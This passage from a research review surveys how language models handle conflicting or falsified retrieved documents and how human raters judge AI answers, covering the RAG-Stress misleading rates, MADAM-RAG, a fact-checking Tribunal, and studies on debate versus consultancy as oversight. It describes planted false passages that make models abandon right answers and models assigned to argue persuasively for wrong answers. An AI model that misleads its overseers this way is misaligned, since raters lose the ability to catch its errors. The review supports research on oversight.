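| Kimi-K2.6 | 100% | 88.3 | 1.0 |
| Grok 4.3 | 100% | 73.0 | 5.7 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 98.8% | 33.0 | 2.3 |
| GPT-5.4 | 100% | 6.3 | 13.8 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 99.5% | 0.0 | 8.2 |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 99.2% | 0.7 | 43.7 |

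With everything else equal, siding with the source that has the better record seems right, though Zhang and colleagues don't score either choice as correct. All seven models could tell which source was more reliable, but some barely used that knowledge. Asking a model whether a source is credible is therefore a poor way to check whether credibility affected its verdict.

Restating the relevant facts just before the decision helped Qwen3.5-27B, whose shift rose from 1.0 to 25.6 points. It reached 64.4 points when the prompt also organized the facts by source and gave a rule for weighing them. The shift of a smaller model, Qwen3.5-9B, hardly changed.

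Repetition can also affect which claim a model favors. *Whose Facts Win?* (Schuster, Gautam and Markert, 2026) tested 13 older open models, such as Qwen2.5 and Llama 3.1, with invented facts attributed to invented sources. The models generally preferred claims from government agencies and newspapers to claims from private individuals and social media users, but repeating a claim from a less credible source could reverse that preference.

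In the scenarios by Zhang and colleagues, two reports came either from separate observations or from one shared observation. This difference moved GPT-6 Sol's choices by 42.3 points and GPT-5.4's by 75.0. Both models can evidently discount copies, at least when the text states where each report came from, but web pages that copy one another rarely state this.

### When a document contradicts the model's memory

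In *RAG-Stress*, Zhou, Chen and colleagues (2026) measured how often a false document makes a model give up a right answer. They asked each of 15 systems a set of questions without documents and kept the ones it answered correctly. They then supplied a passage with one statement edited to support a particular wrong answer. The misleading rate is the share of the kept questions on which the system switched to that answer.

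One instruction was to treat the documents as the main source of truth even if they seemed mistaken. The other allowed the systems to fall back on their own knowledge. The table gives average misleading rates on TriviaQA, a set of trivia questions.

| Systems | May use own knowledge | Must trust the documents |
|---|---|---|
| Seven commercial or large models, including GPT-5.6 and Claude Opus 4.6 | 9.8% | 21.9% |
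| Four small open models | 24.5% | 37.0% |
| Four agents trained to search | 37.6% | 48.0% |

Results were similar on medical exam questions, with the rate for the first group rising from 11.1% to 24.0% on those in English. The rate also varied with the position of the false statement. With instructions to trust the documents, it averaged 37.0% on TriviaQA when the statement came near the end of the text, 31.4% near the beginning and 30.3% in the middle.

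In a separate test of two small models by Zhou and colleagues, the stricter instruction to trust the documents made the models abandon right answers 14.0 and 9.7 points more often, with no clear gain in correcting their own mistakes. That makes the instruction a poor choice for a system that searches for counter-evidence to mostly true claims. GPT-5 had a similar problem when a single harmful health page changed its answer.

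### When the model has already answered

A model asked to check its own answer has that answer in the conversation. In *Can Search Agents Correct Their Own Errors?*, Pagadala, Rao and Ganguly (2026) tested whether this prevents correction. They used wrong answers that each model had produced itself, unlike the experiments with planted hypotheses in agent search. They replayed the wrong answer and then supplied passages containing the right one, so the model didn't need to search.

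| Model | No earlier answer | "The answer is …" from the model | User insists on it and asks for confirmation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nemotron 3 Nano | 73.2% | 57.2% | 40.3% |
| gpt-oss-120b | 94.9% | 92.9% | 82.4% |

Qwen3.5 and Gemma 4 lost at most 3.5 points. When the user insisted, Nemotron repeated the wrong answer about half the time. When gpt-oss stopped giving a right answer, it declined to answer more often than it agreed with the user.

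The other experiments let Qwen3.5 and Nemotron search, to separate finding evidence from using it. When each search returned 20 results instead of five, the models found 8.6 points more of the documents containing the answer, but accuracy changed by only 0.5 points (95% confidence interval −5.0 to 6.0). In a smaller test with about 25 questions per model, the experimenters put a page containing the answer at the top of the first results. The agents opened a decisive source in only 36% to 46% of runs.

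Putting the decisive passage directly into the prompt worked much better, raising accuracy by 51.0 points for Qwen3.5 and 22.4 points for Nemotron compared with an uninformative passage. Even with the decisive passage in the prompt, Nemotron searched until it reached its limit in 19 of 51 runs and returned no answer.

A counter-evidence system should give the model the text of opposing passages rather than links, and ask for its judgment in a new conversation. If a check fails, developers need to know which step failed, because a better retriever can't help if the model never opens the pages it finds.

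### Naming the conflict first

Cattan and colleagues had a model identify the type of conflict before writing its answer. The table shows how often Gemini 2.5 Flash, with reasoning on, gave the kind of response expected for each type.

| Type of conflict | Ordinary prompt | Names the type first | Told the correct type |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 78.4% | 74.7% | 90.1% |
| Compatible answers | 83.3% | 83.3% | 94.7% |
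| Outdated or wrong results | 74.2% | 75.8% | 80.3% |
| Real disagreement | 36.2% | 73.3% | 87.9% |

Nearly all the improvement was on real disagreements. With the ordinary prompt, the model tended to give one view or strongly favor one side, so its answers could hide a dispute even when they were well cited. Across all the queries, a model judge rated 96.2% of the factual sentences in its answers as supported by the search results.

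Naming the type of conflict made answers slightly worse when there was no conflict, perhaps because the model sometimes saw one that wasn't there. The best model identified the type correctly for only 65.3% of queries. These models are from 2025, and newer ones may well do better.

### One agent per document

When a model reads all the documents together, an answer found in only one of them can get lost. Wang, Prasad and colleagues (2025), in *Retrieval-Augmented Generation with Conflicting Evidence*, built a system called MADAM-RAG to prevent this:

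1. A separate copy of the model reads each document and answers from that document alone.
2. Another copy, the aggregator, compares the answers and writes a combined one with an explanation.
3. Each document's agent reads the combined answer and can defend or change its own.
4. The process stops after three rounds, or earlier if no agent changes its answer.

Suppose a user asks when Michael Jordan was born. One document gives 1963 for the basketball player, another gives 1956 for a professor of the same name, and a third falsely gives 1998. The system should report the first two years, explain that they belong to different people, and leave out 1998.

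To test this, Wang and colleagues built RAMDocs, a set of 500 questions with an average of 5.5 documents each. Some questions have several valid answers, and some documents are misleading or irrelevant. A response counts as correct only if it includes every valid answer and none of the misleading ones. The table compares MADAM-RAG with giving one model all the documents at once.

| Model | Ambiguous questions only (AmbigDocs) | False documents only (FaithEval) | Both, plus irrelevant documents (RAMDocs) |
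|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | 54.2% → 58.2% | 27.3% → 43.1% | 32.6% → 34.4% |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 41.2% → 52.7% | 38.5% → 57.7% | 20.6% → 26.4% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 51.5% → 63.0% | 21.0% → 38.5% | 25.0% → 28.0% |

The method helped most when there was only one kind of conflict. On RAMDocs the gains were small, and performance fell as the number of misleading documents grew. This is partly because each misleading document in the dataset is a real page with the right answer replaced by a wrong one, so its text may contain little to show that it is false. The agents have to rely on the other documents or on the model's memory.

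MADAM-RAG also calls the model many times per question. Wang and colleagues didn't compare it with asking one model the same number of times and taking a vote, so part of the gain could come from the extra computation.

### An advocate and a challenger on fixed evidence

*Do More Roles or Larger Models Improve LLM Fact-Checking?* (Pavlíček, Kotyrba and colleagues, 2026) makes that comparison for a different system, called Tribunal. An advocate and a challenger separately quote passages that bear on a claim, with the challenger looking for counter-evidence and missing qualifications. An auditor then judges what each quotation shows, without knowing who proposed it or what they took it to prove. A program derives a verdict from the remaining findings, or the system abstains.

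The comparison used 300 claims from AVeriTeC, the dataset of real claims described earlier. For each claim, every method was given the same passages, which mixed the annotators' evidence with passages written for other claims. No method could search for more, so differences in retrieval did not affect the results.

| Method | Correct, of 300 | Decided verdicts | Decided verdicts that were correct | Tokens per claim |
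|---|---|---|---|---|
| One small judge (Qwen3.5 9B) | 186 | 203 | 75% | 3,754 |
| The same judge five times, with passages reordered | 196 | 212 | 77% | 18,678 |
| Tribunal of the same model | 164 | 166 | 78% | 17,244 |
| Judge, replaced by the Tribunal when it decides | 195 | – | – | about 21,000 |
| One larger judge (Qwen3.5 27B) | 156 | 146 | 81% | 3,824 |

The Tribunal's decided verdicts (any verdict other than "not enough information") were about as accurate as the judge's, but it abstained on 132 claims. Using the Tribunal's verdict where it decided, and the judge's otherwise, did as well as the vote at a similar cost. This overturned seven verdicts that the judge had right, but corrected a larger number that the judge had wrong.

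The larger judge did worse because it was stricter. For example, it did not label a claim about two named men sentenced for throwing bacon at a mosque as supported, because the passage described the case without naming them. This was defensible, since its instructions asked for evidence of the whole claim, but it didn't match the annotators' verdict. All the models had at most 31 billion parameters and ran without reasoning, so the ranking might not hold for the strongest current models.

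The auditor's model largely determined the outcome. Two hearings with the same auditor model ended the same way on 85% to 95% of claims, whichever models proposed the quotations. The choice of auditor therefore deserves the most care, but Pavlíček and colleagues found that neither a larger auditor nor one from another developer made the Tribunal's verdicts more reliable.

### One hearing from passages to verdict

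One of their cases shows how a hearing can go wrong. The claim is that tourism makes up 24% of Kenya's GDP, and the correct verdict is "refuted". The judge and the Tribunal read eight passages. Three give the share as 10%, 10.9% and 8.2%, and the other five were written for different claims.

1. The program shuffles the passages and gives them to the advocate and the challenger. Order can already affect the result. When the small judge read the passages for each claim in five different orders, its verdicts were unanimous for only 200 of the 300 claims.
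2. Both roles quote the three figures as evidence against the claim. Repetition can mislead here, because three figures from one tourism report would amount to one piece of evidence, and the passages don't identify their sources. The length of a passage matters too. In the searches by Cattan and colleagues, short snippets gave 1933, 1937 and 1955 for when Toyota "first came", and only the full articles showed that the dates belonged to different events.
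3. The program checks that each quotation appears in its passage, which doesn't show that the quotation is relevant.
4. The auditor agrees that the figures contradict the claim. This is where the model's prior beliefs could have the most influence, since an auditor that remembered a figure near 24% might have explained the others away.
5. The program applies a rule that the period of a numerical comparison must appear in the claim. The auditor gave the period as 2017–2020, but the claim mentions no dates, so the program throws the finding out. With nothing left, the hearing abstains.

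The single judges based on Qwen3.5 9B, Qwen3.5 27B and Gemma 4 correctly answered "refuted". All six versions of the Tribunal abstained, even though every figure in the evidence was less than half the claimed figure.

### A verdict, a summary or the passages

A rater who sees only the verdict "not enough evidence" in the Kenya case does not see the three consistent figures. A verdict that supports or refutes a claim can also rest on a bad reason that the rater does not see. In one test, the researchers removed the real evidence for the claim that being vegan for a year saves 365 animals. The Tribunal then refuted the claim by quoting an unrelated passage about "a prank website called React 365". Showing the quotation beside the verdict would let the rater catch this mistake.

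| What the rater sees | What it can hide |
|---|---|
| A verdict | That the documents disagreed, why they disagreed, and whether another order would have changed the outcome |
| A two-sided summary | Passages the model left out, how strong each side is, and whether several sources repeat one report |
| The passages | Anything the search missed, the text around each excerpt, and links between sources |

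A two-sided summary shows the rater that there is a dispute, but the model still selects the evidence that represents each side. The model may also present a false dispute when one source is out of date. Citations don't solve this, because the rater can use them to check the sentences in the summary but not what it leaves out.

Showing raters the passages themselves hides the least of the model's reasoning, because the passages don't depend on that reasoning once the search has chosen them. But raters must then weigh the passages on their own, and they may be no better than a model at noticing that two pages share a source.

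A reasonable compromise is to show each passage with its date and original source, if the system can find them, and add a short note on the likely reason for the conflict. If the system also gives a verdict, it should judge the passages several times in different orders and tell the rater if the verdict changes. It should also show the answer the model gave without any documents, so the rater can see when the model's memory conflicts with the evidence.

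## Experiments that show people both sides of a claim

The test of anything a system shows raters is whether they then judge claims more accurately. Several experiments have come close to testing this for opposing evidence, but in most of them a model wrote the opposing case or an ordinary search happened to return it.

Average accuracy can mislead in these experiments because it depends on how often the AI is right in that particular test. Opposing evidence should help people when the AI is wrong but could do harm when it is right, so it is more useful to look at the two cases separately. Researchers call accepting a wrong AI output over-reliance, and rejecting a right one under-reliance.

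### Arguments for and against from the same model

Si, Goyal and colleagues (2023), in *Large Language Models Help Humans Verify Truthfulness*, asked 80 crowdworkers to judge 20 claims each, half of them true. The claims were hard because their writers had used Wikipedia to write statements that would fool people. The crowdworkers were split into five groups of 16. The first group saw only the claim, and the second also saw ten Wikipedia passages found by a dense retriever. The third read an explanation from GPT-3.5 that labeled the claim true or false. The fourth saw two GPT-3.5 explanations side by side, one for the claim being true and one for it being false. The fifth got the passages and the one-sided explanation.

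The one-sided explanation's verdict was right for 78% of the claims. The table splits every group's accuracy by whether that verdict was right, even for groups that never saw the explanation.

| What people saw | All claims | Explanation right | Explanation wrong | Minutes per claim |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The claim alone | 59% | 61% | 49% | – |
| Ten passages | 73% | 79% | 54% | 2.5 |
| One-sided explanation | 74% | 87% | 35% | 1.0 |
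| Arguments for both sides | about 69% | 73% | 56% | – |
| Passages and one-sided explanation | about 77% | 87% | 43% | 2.7 |

The two approximate figures are averages of the next two columns, weighted by the 78%.

When the explanation was wrong, people who saw it were less accurate than chance. Arguments for both sides raised their accuracy to 56%, not far above the 49% that people reached with no help, so the arguments mostly stopped people from being misled and did little to show them the truth. When the explanation was right, the arguments lowered accuracy by 14 points. The passages did about as well as the two-sided arguments in both cases, with no statistically significant difference. Adding the passages to a wrong explanation didn't clearly help, although people took the time to read them.

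People did worse with two arguments partly because GPT-3.5 could argue convincingly for the wrong side. One false claim was that Joe Torre ranks third in wins among baseball managers. The argument against it gave his correct rank, fifth, but the argument for it repeated "third" and credited Wikipedia. In other cases, the argument for the wrong side supported the right answer. For example, the argument against the true claim that Neptune has more than 13 moons was that Neptune has 14. In about 27% of the explanations for their judgments, people said that both arguments reached the same answer. A current model would make fewer mistakes like these, which could make its wrong arguments more convincing. It might also refuse to argue for something false, which would be a useful clue.

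This experiment did not test counter-evidence retrieval. GPT-3.5 wrote both arguments from the same ten passages, which were not retrieved to find opposing evidence. It also had to argue against every claim, including true ones that nothing in Wikipedia contradicts. A real search for counter-evidence could return nothing for those claims.

Confidence was a poor guide to accuracy. Among people who had any kind of help, average confidence was above 0.6 on a scale from 0 to 1 even when they were wrong. People were less confident with explanations, whether one-sided or two-sided, than with passages, both when their judgments were right and when they were wrong.

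### How often the one-sided explanation has to be right

Suppose the one-sided explanation is right for a share p of claims. Expected accuracy is then

one-sided explanation: 0.87p + 0.35(1 − p)

arguments for both sides: 0.73p + 0.56(1 − p)

The two are equal when 0.14p = 0.21(1 − p), which gives p = 0.21 / 0.35 = 0.60. If the model is right more than 60% of the time, people do better on average with the one-sided explanation. By the same calculation, the explanation and the passages break even at about 70%.

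| Share of explanations that are right | One-sided explanation | Arguments for both sides | Ten passages |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 61.0% | 64.5% | 66.5% |
| 60% | 66.2% | 66.2% | 69.0% |
| 70% | 71.4% | 67.9% | 71.5% |
| 90% | 81.8% | 71.3% | 76.5% |

The 60% figure has a 95% range of very roughly 35% to 85%, based on the spread in results with 16 people per condition. The calculation assumes that people would treat a better model's explanations as they treated GPT-3.5's.

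Current models are right much more than 60% of the time on most factual questions, which seems to favor the one-sided explanation. But a rater may care more about catching errors than about average accuracy. If 50 of 1,000 answers were wrong, then at the rates in the experiment, raters with one-sided explanations would catch about 18 of the errors and reject about 124 right answers. With arguments for both sides, they would catch 28 errors and reject about 257 right answers. Rejecting 133 more right answers to catch roughly 10 more errors could be worthwhile for drug doses, where a mistake does much more harm than an unneeded second check, but not for trivia.

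### Evidence without the AI's verdict

In *Human-AI Complementarity*, Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025) at Google DeepMind trained a model to check sentences from real Gemini answers. The model splits a sentence into claims, searches the web for passages that support or contradict each one, picks out word-for-word quotes, explains its reasoning and gives a verdict. Ten groups of about 72 people each then judged such sentences. Each group saw a different part of the model's output or none of it.

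The main results cover the 280 sentences on which the model was least confident. Its verdict was right for 60.5% of them.

| What people saw | All 280 sentences | Verdict right | Verdict wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| The sentence alone | 67.3% | 71.3% | 61.5% |
| Search results and selected quotes | 73.3% | 79.3% | 64.0% |
| The same, with reasoning and verdict | 69.8% | 86% | about 45% |

The 45% follows from the other figures in its row and the model's own accuracy.

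Showing the quotes alone helped when the model's verdict was right and did no harm when it was wrong. No other version improved accuracy significantly. Adding the model's reasoning and verdict led people to repeat its mistakes. People shown two full outputs with opposite verdicts, a simple form of debate between models, were 64.9% accurate, no better than people given no help. Jain and colleagues suspect that people ignored some of this material, which was twice as long as anything the other groups read.

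A correct verdict could be that the sentence was inaccurate, so some of the helpful quotes must have been evidence against it. But no group saw only supporting or only opposing quotes, so the experiment can't show how much the opposing ones contributed.

The benefit also didn't last. In a later round with the same pool of raters, unaided accuracy on the full set of sentences had risen from 75.1% to 82.7%, and the quotes no longer made a significant difference. Adding the verdict and the model's confidence to the quotes now made raters less accurate. Professional raters, who do this work every day, may therefore gain less than these results suggest. Jain and colleagues also asked raters how confident they were but didn't analyze the answers.

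Irons, Cooper and colleagues (2026) compared passages and explanations on a simpler task. Their 162 participants checked 15 answers, such as where a study took place, that an AI had supposedly extracted from three articles about threatened animals. About 30% of the answers were deliberately wrong. One group saw the whole article, another saw the three paragraphs that BM25 ranked highest for the answer, and the third saw an explanation from a small language model.

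| | Whole article | Three passages | Model's explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy on all answers | 85.7% | 83.1% | 80.8% |
| Right answers accepted | about 91% | about 84% | about 98% |
| Wrong answers caught | about 74% | about 81% | about 40% |
| Seconds per correct judgment | 45.8 | 33.0 | 25.4 |
| Confidence (1 to 5) | 4.1 | 4.2 | 4.2 |

The approximate figures are calculated from each group's accuracy and the share of answers it accepted, assuming exactly 30% of the answers were wrong. The groups had similar overall accuracy, with no statistically significant differences. But people with explanations caught only about half as many errors as people with passages, and were just as confident.

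The whole article contradicted every wrong answer. The passages probably contradicted many of them by accident. For example, searching for the study's location along with the wrong answer "Alberta, Canada" could easily return the paragraph that places the study in Scotland. The explanation was mostly one-sided because the prompt told the model to justify the answer even when it was wrong, but the model sometimes argued against the answer anyway. Participants didn't know about this prompt, and their instructions described the explanation as a check by a different AI, which may have made them trust it more.

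When an answer summarized several parts of the article, people were more accurate with the whole article than with the explanation. They may also have been more accurate with the whole article than with the passages, but that difference wasn't significant. Three paragraphs may not contain enough to check a summary. For the same reason, counter-evidence that qualifies a claim, like the nursing-home trials of vitamin D, could be hard to recognize in a short excerpt.

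The break-even point between passages and a model's explanation is similar in all three experiments, at about 70% for Si and colleagues and about 74% for both Jain and colleagues and Irons and colleagues. This close agreement is partly luck, because the tasks were so different. But all three experiments suggest that a model's conclusion helps on average only if the model is right most of the time, and that people who see the conclusion catch fewer of the model's errors.

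### Will people read the opposing evidence?

The chatbot users in Ding and colleagues' study seldom checked a citation. People looked at the evidence much more often in *Show me the evidence* (Warren, Shklovski and colleagues, 2026), in which 208 people evaluated an AI's verdicts on eight claims. They could click to reveal two short documents on the same page. 64% of them opened both documents for every claim, and only three people opened none.

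The setting explains some of the difference. Participants were paid to check the AI, and each document was about a paragraph long and one click away. A written explanation also made people less likely to look. Among those who saw only the verdict and a certainty score, 83% opened every document, compared with 55% and 57% in the two groups that also saw an explanation.

Participants chose between using the AI's verdict and doing more research. The AI was right on half the claims.

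| Group | Used the verdict when it was right | Used the verdict when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Verdict and certainty only | 72.8% | 35.5% |
| Explanation of the verdict | 76.1% | 39.5% |
| Explanation of the AI's uncertainty | 71.4% | 32.1% |
| All | 73.4% | 35.7% |

The differences between the groups were not statistically significant. Confidence hardly changed either, averaging about 5.8 out of 7 when the AI was right and 5.7 when it was wrong. Warren and colleagues report no times for individual claims, but they set a limit of five minutes.

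In every group, people had access to at least one document with text that counted against each of the AI's four wrong verdicts. For instance, the AI accepted the claim that all tea bags contain harmful microplastics, but one document stated that some brands contain no plastic. It rejected the claim that Lagan Valley is one of the least wooded areas in Northern Ireland, although a document concluded that it is. People still used a wrong verdict more than a third of the time. The experiment can't show how much the documents helped, because nobody had to judge a claim without them.

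Warren and colleagues left out the sources' names and told participants to assume that the documents were reasonably reliable. Some participants tried to guess the source anyway, and took statistics in the text as a sign that the source was respectable. If the source isn't shown, a dubious page full of numbers might look like the strongest evidence.

### Evaluative AI

Tim Miller's *Explainable AI is Dead, Long Live Explainable AI!* (2023) proposes more broadly that AI systems should often not recommend an answer, an approach it calls evaluative AI. A doctor who suspects a particular disease, for example, would ask the system for the evidence for and against that diagnosis, then do the same for any others worth considering. The person decides which possibilities to examine, and the system may rule out unlikely ones or suggest new ones.

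Le, Miller and colleagues (2024), in *Towards the New XAI*, tested the idea by asking people whether a house would have a low, medium or high price. Here "evidence" meant features of the house, such as its age, and a statistical model gave each feature a weight for each price class:

weight of evidence = log (probability of the feature in that class / probability of the feature in the other classes)

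Suppose 60% of expensive houses are very well built, compared with 20% of the others. The ratio is 3, and the weight is its natural logarithm, about 1.1. The weight is positive, so good construction supports a high price. If the percentages were reversed, the weight would be −1.1 and good construction would count against a high price.

One group saw the AI's predicted price and the evidence behind it. A second group saw that evidence without the prediction, and a third saw the evidence for and against all three price classes, also without a prediction. The third group made the best decisions. It followed the AI's mistakes less often than the group that saw predictions, but was slightly more likely to disagree with the AI when the AI was right.

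Kornowicz (2024), in *An Empirical Examination of the Evaluative AI Framework*, found no such benefit. Participants estimated the probability that each of four people earned more than the median income, based on 20 characteristics. One group had no help, and the other four had a recommendation, the evidence for and against, both of these, or the evidence hidden behind two buttons. The version with buttons was closest to Miller's proposal because it let people choose what to look at, but it didn't significantly improve their estimates, and they engaged only superficially with the evidence.

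Differences between the experiments could explain why their results disagree. Le and colleagues used six features and displayed the evidence automatically, while Kornowicz used 20 and made people ask for it. Le and colleagues also had no group without AI help, so they could show only that two-sided evidence worked better than the other kinds of help. For a counter-evidence search, showing the opposing passage automatically is the safer choice.

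Neither test provides much evidence about retrieved passages, because a house's age doesn't come from a source that might be biased or out of date. A rater reading opposing passages has to judge how reliable they are as well as what they imply.

### Devil's advocates

A devil's advocate argues against whatever position a person or group favors. *Beyond Recommender* (2024) compared an AI in this role with one that made recommendations and one that only offered analysis. The devil's advocate reduced over-reliance but increased under-reliance, whether or not the underlying AI was accurate. Its challenges may be most useful when the person and the AI have made the same mistake, as when a rater finds an AI's wrong answer plausible, because a recommendation would then only confirm the error.

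This pattern matches what Si and colleagues found when people saw arguments for both sides. If the model is usually right, an advocate that challenges every answer will mostly challenge correct ones, and some people will give up a correct answer as a result.

Showing people an alternative answer may not be enough to help them find errors. In *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026), people saw a model's top two candidate answers. Their accuracy rose by 17.4 points on the 46 questions the model had answered correctly. On the 76 it had answered incorrectly, the gain was 5.3 points and not statistically significant.

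*AI, Help Me Think—but for Myself* (2025) mentions a system closer to counter-evidence retrieval, which used a language model to search for biomedical papers for and against an AI's suggestions. It also describes a devil's advocate that argues against either the AI's recommendation or the majority's opinion in group decisions.

### The comparison nobody has made

None of these experiments compared the accuracy of people who saw a model's answer and its chosen quotation with that of people who also saw retrieved counter-evidence. The study of biased health search results came closest to varying the evidence itself, but the researchers chose the pages by hand and didn't label the opposing ones.

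A proper test would need at least three groups, all of which would see the claim and the model's quotation. The first would see nothing else, the second would also see two more supporting passages, and the third would also see two passages from a counter-evidence search. The second group is needed because any additional reading might make people more careful. The test should include both true and false claims.

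A new experiment would also have to be larger than the one by Si and colleagues, where each group made about 320 judgments but only around 70 concerned claims the model had got wrong. To have an 80% chance of detecting a rise from 35% to 45% in the share of errors caught, each group would need to make about 370 judgments of wrong answers. In practice it would need more, because judgments by the same person tend to resemble one another. If only 10% of the answers were wrong, which might be realistic, each group would need to make at least 3,700 judgments in total.

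## Raters who have already seen the model's answer

An experiment like that would also have to specify when people see the model's answer. In practice, raters nearly always see it before any opposing evidence, and may already believe it by the time that evidence appears. Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2026), in *Confirmation Bias*, studied people in this position and gave them far more time to check than most raters get.

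### Twenty minutes of research per answer

In the main study, 106 paid freelancers each judged 48 questions over several weeks. The questions covered contract law, evidence law, surgery and the invented language Lojban, and each had two possible answers. Participants first gave a probability for each answer. They then read GPT-4's answer and reasoning, knowing only that the model was "correct most of the time, but not all of the time", and gave new probabilities. Finally, they researched the question online for about 20 minutes, without chatbots, and gave their final probabilities. GPT-4 was right on 36 of the 48 questions.

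Half the participants also received six research questions from GPT-4 to help them check its answer. For the Lojban translation of "At the funeral, I could do nothing but cry", GPT-4 suggested looking up the two words that differed between the possible answers.

Accuracy was 73% with the research questions and 74% without them, and the difference was not significant. Each participant did up to 16 hours of research. They would have scored 75% if they had accepted every answer without reading it.

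The research also raised people's confidence in GPT-4's wrong answers, even among the last 39 participants, who earned a $15 bonus for almost every question they got right. It raised confidence in right answers more, so it did some good. One participant sided with a wrong answer because there was "no information which specifically disputed the answer provided by AI". This is the inference from silence discussed earlier, and it is especially weak when a layperson is searching an unfamiliar field.

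Recchia and colleagues attribute the rise to confirmation bias. The rise alone doesn't prove bias, because someone who looks hard for problems with a usually reliable answer and finds none should become a little more confident. A better test would compare these participants with people who did the same research without seeing the answer. The extended version of *Confirmation bias* (2025) describes such a group, but it had only ten people and the researchers did not assign them at random.

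Those ten also averaged 73%, but their scores varied much more. Two got 43 and 42 questions right, more than any of the 106 people who had seen GPT-4's answers, and two got only 24 and 28. The one who got 43 right must have correctly answered at least seven of the twelve questions GPT-4 got wrong. Unless the two top scorers already knew the subjects, an ordinary web search could turn up the evidence against many of the model's mistakes. Most people who had seen the model's answers didn't find that evidence or didn't recognize it.

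The suggested research questions did not work well. Experts judged that only 39% of the questions for GPT-4's twelve wrong answers were likely to lead a non-expert toward the right answer, rising to 55% for those GPT-4 had marked high priority. In the first wave of 67 participants, people with the suggestions did slightly worse than people without them (72% against 74%), perhaps because the suggestions took up their time.

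The suggestions gave people more to look up but no opposing passages, and they came from the same model that had made the mistakes, so this did not test counter-evidence retrieval.

### Arguments for both answers, then a conversation

The preliminary study comes closer to showing people both sides. In it, 192 people each answered four questions on the same subjects with help from GPT-3.5. They recorded a first guess and then questioned the model freely. Half of them first read two arguments by the model, one for each answer. The researchers chose the questions so that the model, when asked directly, answered three of each person's four questions correctly.

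| | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| The model alone | 75% |
| People who questioned the model | 69% |
| People who read both arguments, then questioned the model | 73% |

People who only questioned the model did significantly worse than the model alone, while those who had read both arguments did not. The difference between the two groups of people was not significant.

The arguments made people more cautious about following the model. Someone who started at 50% and moved toward the model's answer by the average amount would have ended at about 74% with the arguments and 83% without them. On the questions the model got wrong, people who had read both arguments were more accurate. If the whole four-point gap came from those questions, accuracy on them rose by about 16 points. Unlike the earlier experiment with two-sided explanations, this one found no matching loss when the model was right.

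The gain on wrong answers is promising but uncertain. Recchia and colleagues hadn't planned that analysis, and it rests on 96 judgments per group. The model's position also changed during some conversations. In 20 of the 72 conversations where people reached the right answer despite the model's wrong one, the model's messages had included arguments for the right answer.

### Debate compared with consultancy

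Researchers who study how people can supervise more capable AI systems use the term "consultancy" for the usual arrangement, in which a rater hears one model argue for one answer. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) points out that anyone deciding whether to accept a chatbot's answer is in the same position. It also notes that many of the raters' mistakes in earlier experiments happened because the model had obscured the relevant evidence. In debate, two models argue for opposite answers, so each can help its own case by bringing up what the other leaves out.

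Early results favored debate. *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (Khan et al., 2024) reported that people judging debates about a story they couldn't read judged correctly up to 88% of the time. *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* (Kenton, Siegel et al., 2024) used weaker language models as judges and found that debate beat consultancy on every type of task tested.

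In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025) tested debate on people with strong prior beliefs. They recruited 34 people with mainstream views on COVID-19 and 34 skeptics to judge factual claims about the disease, such as the claim that homemade cloth masks block bacteria and viruses less well than surgical ones. Participants recorded a judgment, then spent three rounds with either one GPT-4o consultant or two GPT-4o debaters, all of which could cite reference sources.

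| Participants | Debate: before → after | Consultancy: before → after |
|---|---|---|
| All | 63.2% → 70.1% | 61.4% → 60.0% |
| Mainstream views | 64.2% → 71.1% | 63.4% → 55.9% |
| Skeptical views | 62.0% → 69.0% | 59.3% → 64.3% |

Debate helped both people with mainstream views and skeptics by about seven points. Its advantage over consultancy was large for people with mainstream views, but under five points and not statistically significant for skeptics. People's confidence matched their accuracy better after debates.

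Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) found a similar pattern in the newest study with human judges, *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*. They asked people about little-known scientific and technological developments, with Claude Opus 4.5 as debater and consultant. They chose participants so that about half started with a false belief about the topic. Accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6% after a debate, and went from 51.3% to 48.8% after a consultancy.

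The 16-point gain probably overstates the benefit of debate. A group that starts at 41% on two-way questions would move toward 50% just by guessing again. Judging by the percentages, the group had only 92 people, too few to distinguish its later score of 57.6% clearly from chance. A second group, whose members later discussed their answers with one another, also improved after reading a debate, from 52.0% to 63.0%, but that gain was not significant after correction for multiple tests.

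### Why the baseline matters

In all of these comparisons, the researchers told the consultant which answer to defend, and about half the time it was the wrong one. Rahman and colleagues report how people did in each case:

| First judgment | Consultant argued for | Sessions | Right at the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right | The right answer | 135 | 89.6% |
| Wrong | The right answer | 83 | 74.7% |
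| Right | The wrong answer | 140 | 49.3% |
| Wrong | The wrong answer | 90 | 18.9% |

Combining the rows, people ended up right 83.9% of the time when the consultant was right and 37.4% when it was wrong. If the consultant is right for a share p of claims, expected accuracy is

0.839p + 0.374(1 − p)

A debate always includes both answers, so its 70.1% doesn't depend on p. The two methods are equal when p is about 0.70, close to the break-even points in the experiments on explanations and passages.

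| Share of answers that are right | Consultancy | Debate | Accept every answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 60.7% | 70.1% | 50% |
| 75% | 72.3% | 70.1% | 75% |
| 90% | 79.3% | 70.1% | 90% |

Debate beats consultancy by nine points when the consultant is right half the time. When the consultant is right 75% of the time, as in Recchia and colleagues' studies, consultancy does slightly better than debate, and accepting every answer does better than both. In practice, people would probably trust a more reliable consultant more, which would help when it was right and hurt when it was wrong.

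Kenton and colleagues acknowledge that a consultant who is wrong half the time is probably a weak baseline. They also tested open consultancy, in which the model argues for the answer it would choose itself, and a matching form of debate in which a second model opposes that choice. The model chose correctly on 71% to 88% of questions, depending on the type of task. Compared with open consultancy, debate made judges slightly less accurate when the model chose correctly and much more accurate when it chose wrongly. The open consultant convinced judges of wrong answers about as easily as right ones. On reading tasks, where the model was right most often, judges were more accurate overall with open consultancy.

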